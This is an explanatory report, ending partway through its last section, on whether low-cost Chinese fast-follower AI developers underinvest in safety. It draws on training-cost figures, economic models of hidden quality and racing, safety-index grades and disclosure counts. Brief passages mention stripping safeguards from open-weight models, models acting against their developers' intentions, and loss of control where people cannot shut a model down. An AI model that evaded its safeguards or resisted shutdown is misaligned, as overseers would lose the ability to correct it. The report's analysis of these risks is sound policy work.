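# Do cost-focused fast-follower AI developers underinvest in safety?

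## What are fast-follower AI developers, and what would underinvesting in safety mean?

A fast-follower AI developer reproduces the abilities of the most advanced models some months after they appear, usually at much lower cost. These are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best-known fast follower is DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning, and let anyone download it. The release alarmed investors, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip maker Nvidia's resulting loss as the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

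Cheap models give many more people access to powerful tools, and a model that helps programmers find software flaws can also help thieves find them. Developers can reduce these risks, but testing and safeguards cost money, and a company that competes on price has a reason to spend less on them. Whether fast followers spend too little depends on which companies count as fast followers and what "too little" means.

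### Leaders, followers and latecomers

A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable in the world when it releases them. At the end of 2026, the frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many test scores into a capabilities index. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States.

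Four Chinese start-ups best fit the description of a fast follower: DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of the GLM models) and MiniMax. They work with far less compute (processor time) than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). MiniMax has no training clusters of its own. It calls this a "light-asset" strategy in its prospectus, which ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* examines.

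Even DeepSeek is not purely a cost-focused fast follower. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Its valuation rests on its standing as a national champion. Such a company may keep its prices low for reasons other than taking customers from rivals.

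A well-funded latecomer is a developer that entered late or fell behind but spends on the same scale as the leaders. One example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data center. Meta is also a well-funded latecomer. It gave away its Llama models for years, fell behind, and then hired researchers in large numbers. If safety work at xAI and Meta turns out to be as limited as DeepSeek's, small budgets can't fully explain thin safety work.

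Alibaba and Mistral are harder to classify. Alibaba's Qwen models trail the frontier, and many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters. That fits a fast follower, but Alibaba's wealth is more typical of a latecomer. It has its own cloud business, and together with Tencent it put about 120 billion yuan (roughly $17 billion) into AI capital spending in a single quarter, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). Mistral, a French company, also releases open-weight models behind the frontier, but it is subject to European law and does not face the American chip export controls that restrict its Chinese rivals. Most fast followers are Chinese, short of chips and committed to open weights, which makes it hard to tell which of these factors shapes their safety work. Alibaba and Mistral each lack part of that combination, so they are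 more informative than another typical case would be.

### Why following costs less

Most of the compute that AI companies spend on research goes into experiments, and only a small part goes into the final run that produces a model. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up about 12% of MiniMax's research compute, excluding its video models. A developer that finds a working method has also spent compute on methods that failed. A follower can avoid some of that spending in several ways.

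The simplest way to catch up is to read published research. Even when researchers publish little, news that something is possible helps others decide what to pursue. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Researchers also take know-how with them when they change jobs, as when they leave OpenAI for Mistral. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a "Mistral exodus" from Meta's research laboratory in 2023. Researchers also move from followers to the leaders, which pay better.

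Open weights let a developer start from someone else's finished model. Many Chinese companies began by building on Meta's Llama. The saving is large because the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text, uses nearly all the processor time (about 96% for DeepSeek's V3).

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which the follower collects by asking the stronger model many questions. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have drawn 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The size of the copy limits how well it performs. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the copy scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, while a copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation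 cuts the compute needed several-fold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling without permission, and a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to this practice. Whether the copy keeps the original model's safeguards is a separate question.

Fast followers also benefit from improvements in chips and algorithms over time. V3 saves processor time by using a mixture-of-experts design, in which only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are used for each token, and by doing much of its arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models released at most a year earlier.

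Following is still expensive, even with these savings. Epoch AI doubts that they add up to a factor of ten, and notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Moonshot has moved away from an approach based on distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Huxiu reports that for Kimi K3, released in 2026, the company focused on scaling up the first stage of training.

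### What the cheap models cost

DeepSeek's own figures did more than anything else to establish the idea of the cheap copy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the hours each stage took on Nvidia's H800 chips and prices them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the number of chips and the running times for the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3. The rest of the table follows from these figures.

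| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning from raw text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training (instruction and preferences) | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | about 101,000 | about $0.2 million |
| R1 | about 41,000 | about $0.08 million |
| R1: preparing training data | 5,000 | $0.01 million |

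V3's listed training costs add up to $5.576 million, and R1's to about $294,000, the figure in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek states that the V3 total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes salaries and uses a rental price for computing rather than the cost of buying a cluster. The R1 total omits the cost of V3, on which R1 was built, and, judging by the arithmetic, the preliminary trials that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites outside estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. Neither total has a line for safety testing. Post-training, the stage in which a developer would normally teach a model to decline harmful requests, accounts for about $10,000 of V3's total, which suggests that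 processor time for training was not the expensive part of safety.

Those figures are now out of date. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, puts the training cost of leading Chinese models at perhaps a tenth of that of their foreign rivals. Even a tenth is now a large sum, since Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) in its first round of outside investment, and Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026. Their revenue is much smaller than that of the leading American developers. Huxiu estimates that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together earn about $2 billion a year, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. So the followers have money, but it comes from investors who expect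 growth, and they still charge very little. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that in September 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash in off-peak hours, while giving the weights away under a permissive licence.

### How far behind they are

Estimates of the lag behind the frontier range from about three to ten months. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind, in a paper quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4 Pro and estimated eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, from June 2026, performs about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four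 months in the first part of 2026. The gap in hacking skills was wider in October, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

Much of the disagreement over the size of the gap comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private. Half a year is a reasonable working estimate, though the gap is somewhat longer on secret tests.

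### What safety work consists of

Safety practice is the work of finding and reducing the harm a model could do. Its main parts are these:

- Testing. Staff or outside experts examine the model before release. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether it could help cause severe harm, for example in cyberattacks or biology.
- Safeguards, which stop a model from assisting with harm. The developer trains some of them into the model, and the service that hosts it can add others, such as a filter on questions and answers.
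- Security against people who would steal the model or tamper with it.
- Release rules. Some developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold.
- Incident reporting: telling the authorities, other developers or the public when something has gone wrong.
- Research into methods that would make any of this work better.

CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. The developer also cannot recall the model once its weights are released. The safety of open-weight models therefore depends mostly on testing before release and on the decision whether to release them at all.

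### Three meanings of underinvestment

Underinvestment is spending less on safety than some standard, and people who argue about fast followers often have different standards in mind.

One standard is the level of safety work at the leading companies. Applying it requires running the same outside tests on the follower's and leader's models and checking both companies' published documents against the same questions. Timing complicates the comparison, because Z.ai's work on GLM-5.2 could be measured against what OpenAI was doing in June 2026 or what it did in December 2025, when it released a model of about the same strength. The December comparison seems fairer for the danger of misuse, which depends on what the model can do. Company size also complicates the comparison. A company with a tenth of Anthropic's budget could spend the same share on safety and still get only a tenth of the work,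 yet a proper test of whether a model helps with biological weapons costs a small company about as much as a large one.

Another standard is the developer's own promises. This kind of shortfall is the easiest to prove, since the company's actions can be compared with what it said it would do. But the standard is unfair in one respect, because a company that has promised nothing cannot fall short.

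The most demanding standard is the level of safety spending society would choose, where the last dollar prevents only a dollar's worth of harm, counting harm to everyone and not just to the company and its customers. Showing that a developer falls short requires estimates of how likely and how bad the harms are, how far more safety work would reduce them, and how much a release adds to the danger. Nobody has precise estimates of these. A release adds little if criminals can already get the same help from another model, but it may add a lot if the other models have working safeguards and the new model's can be removed.

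If the leaders spend too little on safety, a follower that matches them also underinvests by society's standard. But a follower that spends much less than the leaders might still spend enough if its models were too weak to do serious damage.

Safety spending would be the natural evidence for all three standards, but almost no developer publishes it. Epoch AI divided the expenses of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, and could not separate out staff for Anthropic. Some safety spending would be hard to identify in any accounts. MiniMax pays outside firms for content moderation and data labelling, and the same post-training that makes a model helpful can teach it to refuse. We therefore have to use a company's practices as a proxy, meaning which tests it ran, what it published and how its models behave when outsiders probe them. The proxy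 is imperfect because a company may do good safety work cheaply or borrow methods that the leaders have published. Limited safety practices are therefore stronger evidence of risk than of low spending.

### The comparison with generic drugs

Generic drugs have a much longer history than low-cost AI models. A generic drug is a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired, and its maker wins approval by showing that it matches the original. Like fast followers, generic makers skip most of the cost of discovery and compete largely on price. Economists call their product a credence good because buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. A patient who fails to recover rarely knows whether the pill was at fault, much as a business that rents a model rarely knows how carefully anyone tested it. Governments address this problem through good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for how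 companies make, test and document medicines. Those rules depend on data integrity, which means that records are complete, accurate and made when the work was done. Some manufacturers falsified their records, regulators responded in several different ways, and researchers have had decades to study the results. The comparison is loose, since no AI developer has to prove that its copy equals an original, but the history of generic drugs shows what companies did when buyers could see little besides price.

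## Why might competing on price lead a developer to cut safety work?

A buyer who cannot tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one has no reason to pay more for it. The careful developer then has a cost that its rivals avoid, and if it competes on price, it cannot pass that cost on to buyers. Most of the theory behind this worry comes from older economics research on used cars and repair shops, and the objections mostly concern how AI differs from those markets.

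### When buyers cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers would value it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars must have the same price, p, and only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of p/2, which buyers value at three quarters of p. No buyer will pay p for that, whatever p is, so no cars are sold.

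AI developers, unlike car owners, choose how good their product is, but they face much the same incentive. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge sellers as a group, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group. If customers think of Chinese open-weight models as a single category, Moonshot pays for all of its own careful testing, but that testing improves DeepSeek's reputation too.

Economists call a product an experience good if buyers can judge its quality once they use it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give wine as an example. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, such as car repairs, whose quality stays hidden even after the sale. Much of AI safety is a credence good. A company can use a model for years without learning whether its developer tested it for help with biological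 weapons, because the company's staff would not ask for such help.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) finds that market prices can keep experts honest even when quality is hidden, under certain conditions. One condition is that customers can verify what the expert did or that the law makes the expert liable for doing too little. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) finds, however, that some fraud always persists in its model of a competitive market. Both papers describe experts who decide what each customer needs, as a mechanic does, whereas an AI developer sells much the same model to everyone. The condition about verification and liability is still relevant to AI developers. Outsiders can rarely confirm which tests a developer ran, and it is hard to hold a developer responsible for a model that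 its customers retrain and deploy in their own way.

### The price that keeps a seller honest

A company that expects to sell for many years may also keep quality up to protect its reputation and future sales. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this incentive is enough to maintain quality. They assume that courts don't enforce promises about quality, that sellers care only about money, and that all buyers stop buying from a seller once its cheating becomes known.

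In a simple version of their model, a seller sells one unit per period, where a period is the time buyers take to notice low quality. A unit costs cH to make well and cL to make badly, and it sells for P. The interest rate per period is r.

An honest seller earns P − cH every period, forever. That stream of income is worth (P − cH)/r today. A cheat earns the larger amount P − cL, but only once, at the end of the first period, and this is worth (P − cL)/(1 + r) today. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

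(P − cH)/r ≥ (P − cL)/(1 + r).

Multiplying both sides by r(1 + r) and collecting the terms in P gives

P ≥ cH + r(cH − cL).

So the price must exceed the cost of good quality by a premium equal to the saving from cheating multiplied by the interest rate. Suppose good quality costs 10 and bad quality costs 8. If the interest rate is 5%, the price must be at least 10.10, and at that price honesty and cheating are both worth exactly 2. If the rate is 100%, the price must be at least 12. If competition pushes the price down to 10, an honest seller earns nothing and a cheat still gains, whatever the interest rate. Klein and Leffler conclude that sellers always cheat at the competitive price, and that buyers who foresee this will pay only for low quality.

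An interest rate of 100% is less strange than it looks, because it covers the whole time the cheating goes unnoticed. At 5% a year, interest reaches 100% in about 14 years, but for a start-up whose investors want 40% a year, it takes only about two. If buyers never find out, no premium is large enough to deter cheating. Klein and Leffler also let the cheating company expand production, which raises the required price further. They show that the mechanism breaks down if everyone knows when a company will stop trading, since it then has no later sales to protect.

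Fast followers seem badly placed to earn this premium. They charge little, and when they release a model's weights under a permissive licence, any hosting company can sell the same model without having paid to train or test it. Investments that a company would lose along with its reputation can serve as a kind of deposit against cheating, but MiniMax, which owns no training clusters, has kept some of its investments light. (Owning chips might not help much anyway, because a disgraced developer could resell them.)

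But their prices do not always fall. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that its average price for access over the internet rose about 101% from the start of the year. Its gross margin on that business, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, reached 24.6%. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under the company's former name, reports margins of 3.3% in 2024 and 18.9% in 2025. Z.ai therefore has some power over its prices, but the margin still falls far short of covering its research costs, which were more than twice its revenue in the first half of 2026.

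### Fixed costs and the chance of getting caught

Much safety work costs the same however many customers a company has, whereas the premium formula treats safety as a cost per unit. A hypothetical safety programme costing $30 million a year would have taken 29% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which CAISI puts at $105 million, but would take only 0.3% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion. To recover the cost from customers, Z.ai would have to raise its prices by nearly a third and the larger company by a fraction of a percent.

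Comparing the programme's cost with revenue overstates the burden on a company that relies on investors' money. Z.ai spent about 4.4 times its 2025 revenue on research and development, and the same programme would have been about 6.5% of that budget. Its sales are also growing fast, and at the pace of the first half of 2026 the programme would cost about 11% of revenue. Z.ai could afford it, but the money would have to come out of work that makes its models more capable, and investors and customers can see those improvements for themselves.

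Skipping the programme saves the company money only if the chance of getting caught is low enough. Suppose the programme costs $30 million and discovery would cost the company $200 million in fines and lost business. Skipping it then saves money on average if the chance of discovery is below 15%. At 5%, the expected loss from discovery is $10 million, while at 20% it is $40 million.

The size of the loss matters just as much, and for a listed company it may be far more than $200 million. CAISI puts Z.ai's July 2026 market value at $65 billion, so a scandal that cut it by 1% would cost shareholders $650 million. Skipping the programme would then lose money on average once the chance of discovery passed about 5%. A partly state-owned company such as DeepSeek may worry less about fines or shareholders. Limited liability also caps the loss, so the owners of a company worth $1 billion can lose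 no more than that, even if its model does $50 billion of damage.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Even perfectly informed customers would not pay for all the safety that society wants. If criminals use an open-weight model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital has probably never dealt with the developer, and neither the developer nor its customers pay for the damage. This externality gives every developer, including the leaders, a reason to spend too little on safety, so by itself it cannot explain why followers would do less than leaders. Open weights may make the problem worse, though, because the developer cannot cut off a criminal who has already downloaded the model.

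Some harms would also fall on the developers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe at any one company destroys the future profits of all of them. Each company still counts only its own share of the loss when it decides how fast to go, and adding companies makes each one race harder.

### The race to be first

A developer may also cut safety work to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works well with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

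A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others pick.

The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Beating a successful rival is worth s × e, so the gain per unit of safety given up is se/μ. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n. Gain and cost balance when

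s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that fraction is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. Safety rises with μ, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to a race with maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows every team's |
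|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut safety more, which is consistent with the suspicion that followers underinvest in it. With five teams and maximum enmity, a team with capability 2 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with capability 0.5 chooses 0.1. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity level, up to a maximum of 1. A follower that halves a small lead therefore also halves the leader's safety. Today's developers are closer to this second case because test scores are public and releases are frequent. In this case, a follower does harm mainly by putting pressure on the leader.

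The model fits fast followers imperfectly. It does not include prices, and it allows only the winner to cause a disaster, whereas an open-weight AI system that comes second can still help criminals. A company that plans to stay six months behind is also not trying to win the prize that drives the race.

Gan's newer model is about the speed of development and holds safety's share of compute at 5%. With inputs from another group's scenario, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months. A shared rule would stretch that period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the real danger. In the model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Fast followers that publish their methods and weights move the industry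 a little in that direction, although Gan notes that real releases come late and leave out some research.

### Reasons to expect followers to do enough

Followers can copy safety methods as well as capabilities. A leader may spend years finding out how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but once it publishes the method, a follower can apply it at much lower cost. Some tests are public too. ExploitBench, released by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. In the premium formula, cheaper safety methods lower cH, the cost of good quality. If cH falls from 10 to 8.5, the price needed at an interest rate of 100% drops from 12 to 9. But somebody still has to run the tests on each new model, and CAISI keeps its sensitive biology questions private, so this argument seems stronger for training methods than for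 dangerous-capability evaluations.

Business customers may insist on safety out of self-interest. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for the mistake. A safer model is therefore worth more to the agencies, and the developer can negotiate a higher fee even if nobody holds it liable. Competition also pushes the agencies to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may still invest too little, because it collects only part of the benefit of its work. The paper also deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers have the least reason to pay to reduce.

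Z.ai makes a similar case to its investors, telling them that safety is not a cost item and that business customers look for outside confirmation of its security work before building its models into their systems. A company has good reason to tell shareholders this, but a change in Z.ai's sales makes it more plausible. The share of revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, often for a one-time fee, fell from 73.7% in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest now comes from customers who pay as they use the model and can leave at any time. Klein and Leffler expect reputation to keep sellers honest under these conditions. They also find that a growing company needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future sales to lose, and Z.ai's revenue grew fivefold in a year.

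Weaker models may also need less safety work. GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old OpenAI model overall, and CAISI found it about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model released four months earlier, so defenders had already had some months to prepare. This argument is weaker if the older models had working safeguards, because GLM-5.2's can be removed. It also holds only for a limited time, because followers' models will probably be able to help with a serious attack about half a year after frontier models can.

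Finally, leaders may cut safety work more than followers do. They compete for the largest prize, and in the race model a shrinking lead makes the leader less careful. Leaders have already weakened some of their safety pledges. If followers held steady while leaders cut, the gap in safety work would shrink without anyone becoming safer, so a small gap is poor evidence that followers do enough.

### What the evidence should show

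These arguments make different predictions about who does less safety work, and about which kinds of work they neglect.

| Argument | What the evidence should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot see quality | Developers do more of the work that outsiders can check | Equal care over work that nobody sees |
| Low prices leave no premium | Cheap followers do less than well-funded latecomers, and improve as their margins rise | xAI and Meta do as little as DeepSeek |
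| Fixed costs weigh more on small companies | Safety work grows with revenue, in any country | Small developers match the leaders |
| Cheating rarely comes to light | Practices improve once regulators or large customers start checking | Checks change nothing |
| The harm falls on strangers | Models resist attacks on their users but give help with weapons | Equal protection against both |
| Racing erodes safety | Leaders loosen their rules as followers catch up | Leaders keep their rules as the gap narrows |
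| Followers reuse methods and customers demand safety | Followers match the leaders on safeguards that businesses need | Followers lag even on those |
| Weaker models need less | Followers do what leaders did when their models were equally strong | Followers fall short of that earlier level too |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some are hard to tell apart. If a small developer with low prices does little safety work, either its low prices or the fixed costs of safety work could be the reason, so evidence from DeepSeek or Moonshot alone cannot distinguish the two. Alibaba is a more useful case because it releases cheap open-weight models but could easily pay for a $30 million safety programme. If Alibaba does little safety work, that would count against the fixed-cost explanation.

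## What safety work do fast followers publish?

For most of 2026, fast followers published very little about how they tested their models or decided to release them. But on 3 December, DeepSeek published rules for deciding which of its models people may download. The evidence from before then comes mainly from an expert grading exercise and a count of model releases.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technology. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, judging the companies against fixed standards rather than against each other. Each expert decided how much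 weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. On its scale, an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

Three of the areas matter most here. Risk assessment covers whether a company runs dangerous-capability evaluations, measures how much a model helps real people do harm, and lets outsiders test the model before release. The grade for safety frameworks depends on how well a company's published rules identify risks, set thresholds and assign responsibility. Governance covers the company's legal structure and whether its staff can safely report concerns.

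| Company | Type | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier developer | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | Frontier developer | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier developer | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C− | Yes |
| Meta | Well-funded latecomer | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | D+ | Yes |
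| Z.ai | Fast follower | D− (0.88) | F | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Hard to classify | D− (0.87) | F | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | Well-funded latecomer | F (0.65) | D− | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Fast follower | F (0.47) | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Hard to classify | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

Every low-budget company behind the frontier did badly, as did some well-funded companies. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed risk assessment. Even Anthropic earned only a C+ overall, so a follower that matched the leaders would still fall well short of what the reviewers want.

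Comparing the followers with the leaders' work from six months earlier makes little difference. In the previous edition, from December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. DeepSeek and Z.ai each received a D, and both grades have since fallen.

The reviewers found some good work among the followers. Z.ai was more open than other Chinese companies and had some arrangements for responding to incidents. Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Both companies got a C− for current harms, an area that relies heavily on public safety benchmarks. A company that put most of its effort into what outsiders can easily check would probably do better there than in risk assessment. The institute listed no progress for DeepSeek or Mistral.

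The index omits Moonshot and MiniMax, two of the four typical fast followers. The institute chose companies mainly by their position on a public leaderboard in April 2026, but it kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten.

The survey could have filled some gaps in the public record. It asked 35 questions on topics such as outside testing, whistleblowing and the models companies use internally. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't answer, and xAI failed to reply for the first time since the index began. The index also scores companies on whether they answer, so a company that doesn't loses credit for that as well as the chance to supply better evidence.

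The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It cannot see how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, and it must assume that their official reports are true. Safety culture is also hard to grade from documents. One indicator reflects the institute's own politics, since it gives credit for endorsing a statement the institute organised that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people). That indicator is one of ten in a single area, so it cannot explain much of the gap between 2.66 and 0.47. Small gaps are less reliable, and Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba is too small to matter.

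### A count of published test results

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, checked whether each of the 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 had a published safety-test result. The result had to be for that specific model, so a general statement about the company's commitment to safety would not count, and neither would a test of an earlier version. The rule is strict but sensible, because further training can change how a model behaves.

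Chinese AI firms published safety test results for only 31 of 857 model releases (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the researchers' count. Nine releases (1.1%) had results available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no test results for the model itself.

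The 3.6% figure probably makes the situation look worse than it is. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many small models and minor variants, and a weak model from 2022 doesn't need a biological weapons test. If each company released only ten important models, and all 31 results were for those models, then about a third of them would have published results and a tenth would have had them by launch, which is still a poor record.

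The delay in publishing is harder to excuse. At least 22 of the 31 results came out after the model was released. For example, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published safety results for it in September, in the peer-reviewed version of its paper. Late results can still help people decide whether to use a model, but they cannot inform the decision to release its weights, which other people have already downloaded by then.

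The count covers nine Chinese developers: the large technology companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, along with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It therefore describes Chinese developers in general better than it describes cost-focused fast followers, and it cannot show whether developers elsewhere publish more.

SemiAnalysis also has a point of view. It sells a newsletter about chips and AI, and often writes about American restrictions on China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calls the rivalry between the two countries an "Intelligence War" and presents the firm's own data on smuggled Nvidia chips. Readers have some reason to be careful about what the firm chooses to count, but anyone can check that no results were published.

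### Promises made in Seoul and Beijing

Some followers had promised to publish more than this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed, and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not.

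The frontier developers, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks by June 2026. Z.ai still had none, sixteen months after the deadline, and the Future of Life Institute was urging Mistral to publish a full one. Judged by developers' own promises, Z.ai is the clearest case of underinvestment among the fast followers. DeepSeek had published less safety work than Z.ai but, unlike Z.ai, had made no promise in Seoul.

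A company may publish a framework and not follow it. xAI has one, but the reviewers found that nothing in it ties a breached threshold to a release decision, and they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Among the leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Comparing fast followers with the leaders therefore means using a standard that changes and has recently dropped.

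In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and fourteen other companies signed a set of safety commitments drafted by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety measures. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not have to publish danger thresholds by a fixed date, so it is harder to show that any of them has broken its commitments. The SemiAnalysis count fits badly with the promise of openness, although many of the 857 releases came before the promise.

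### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

DeepSeek's new policy is much more specific than those commitments. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the public version, a 12-page summary, in detail. The summary covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

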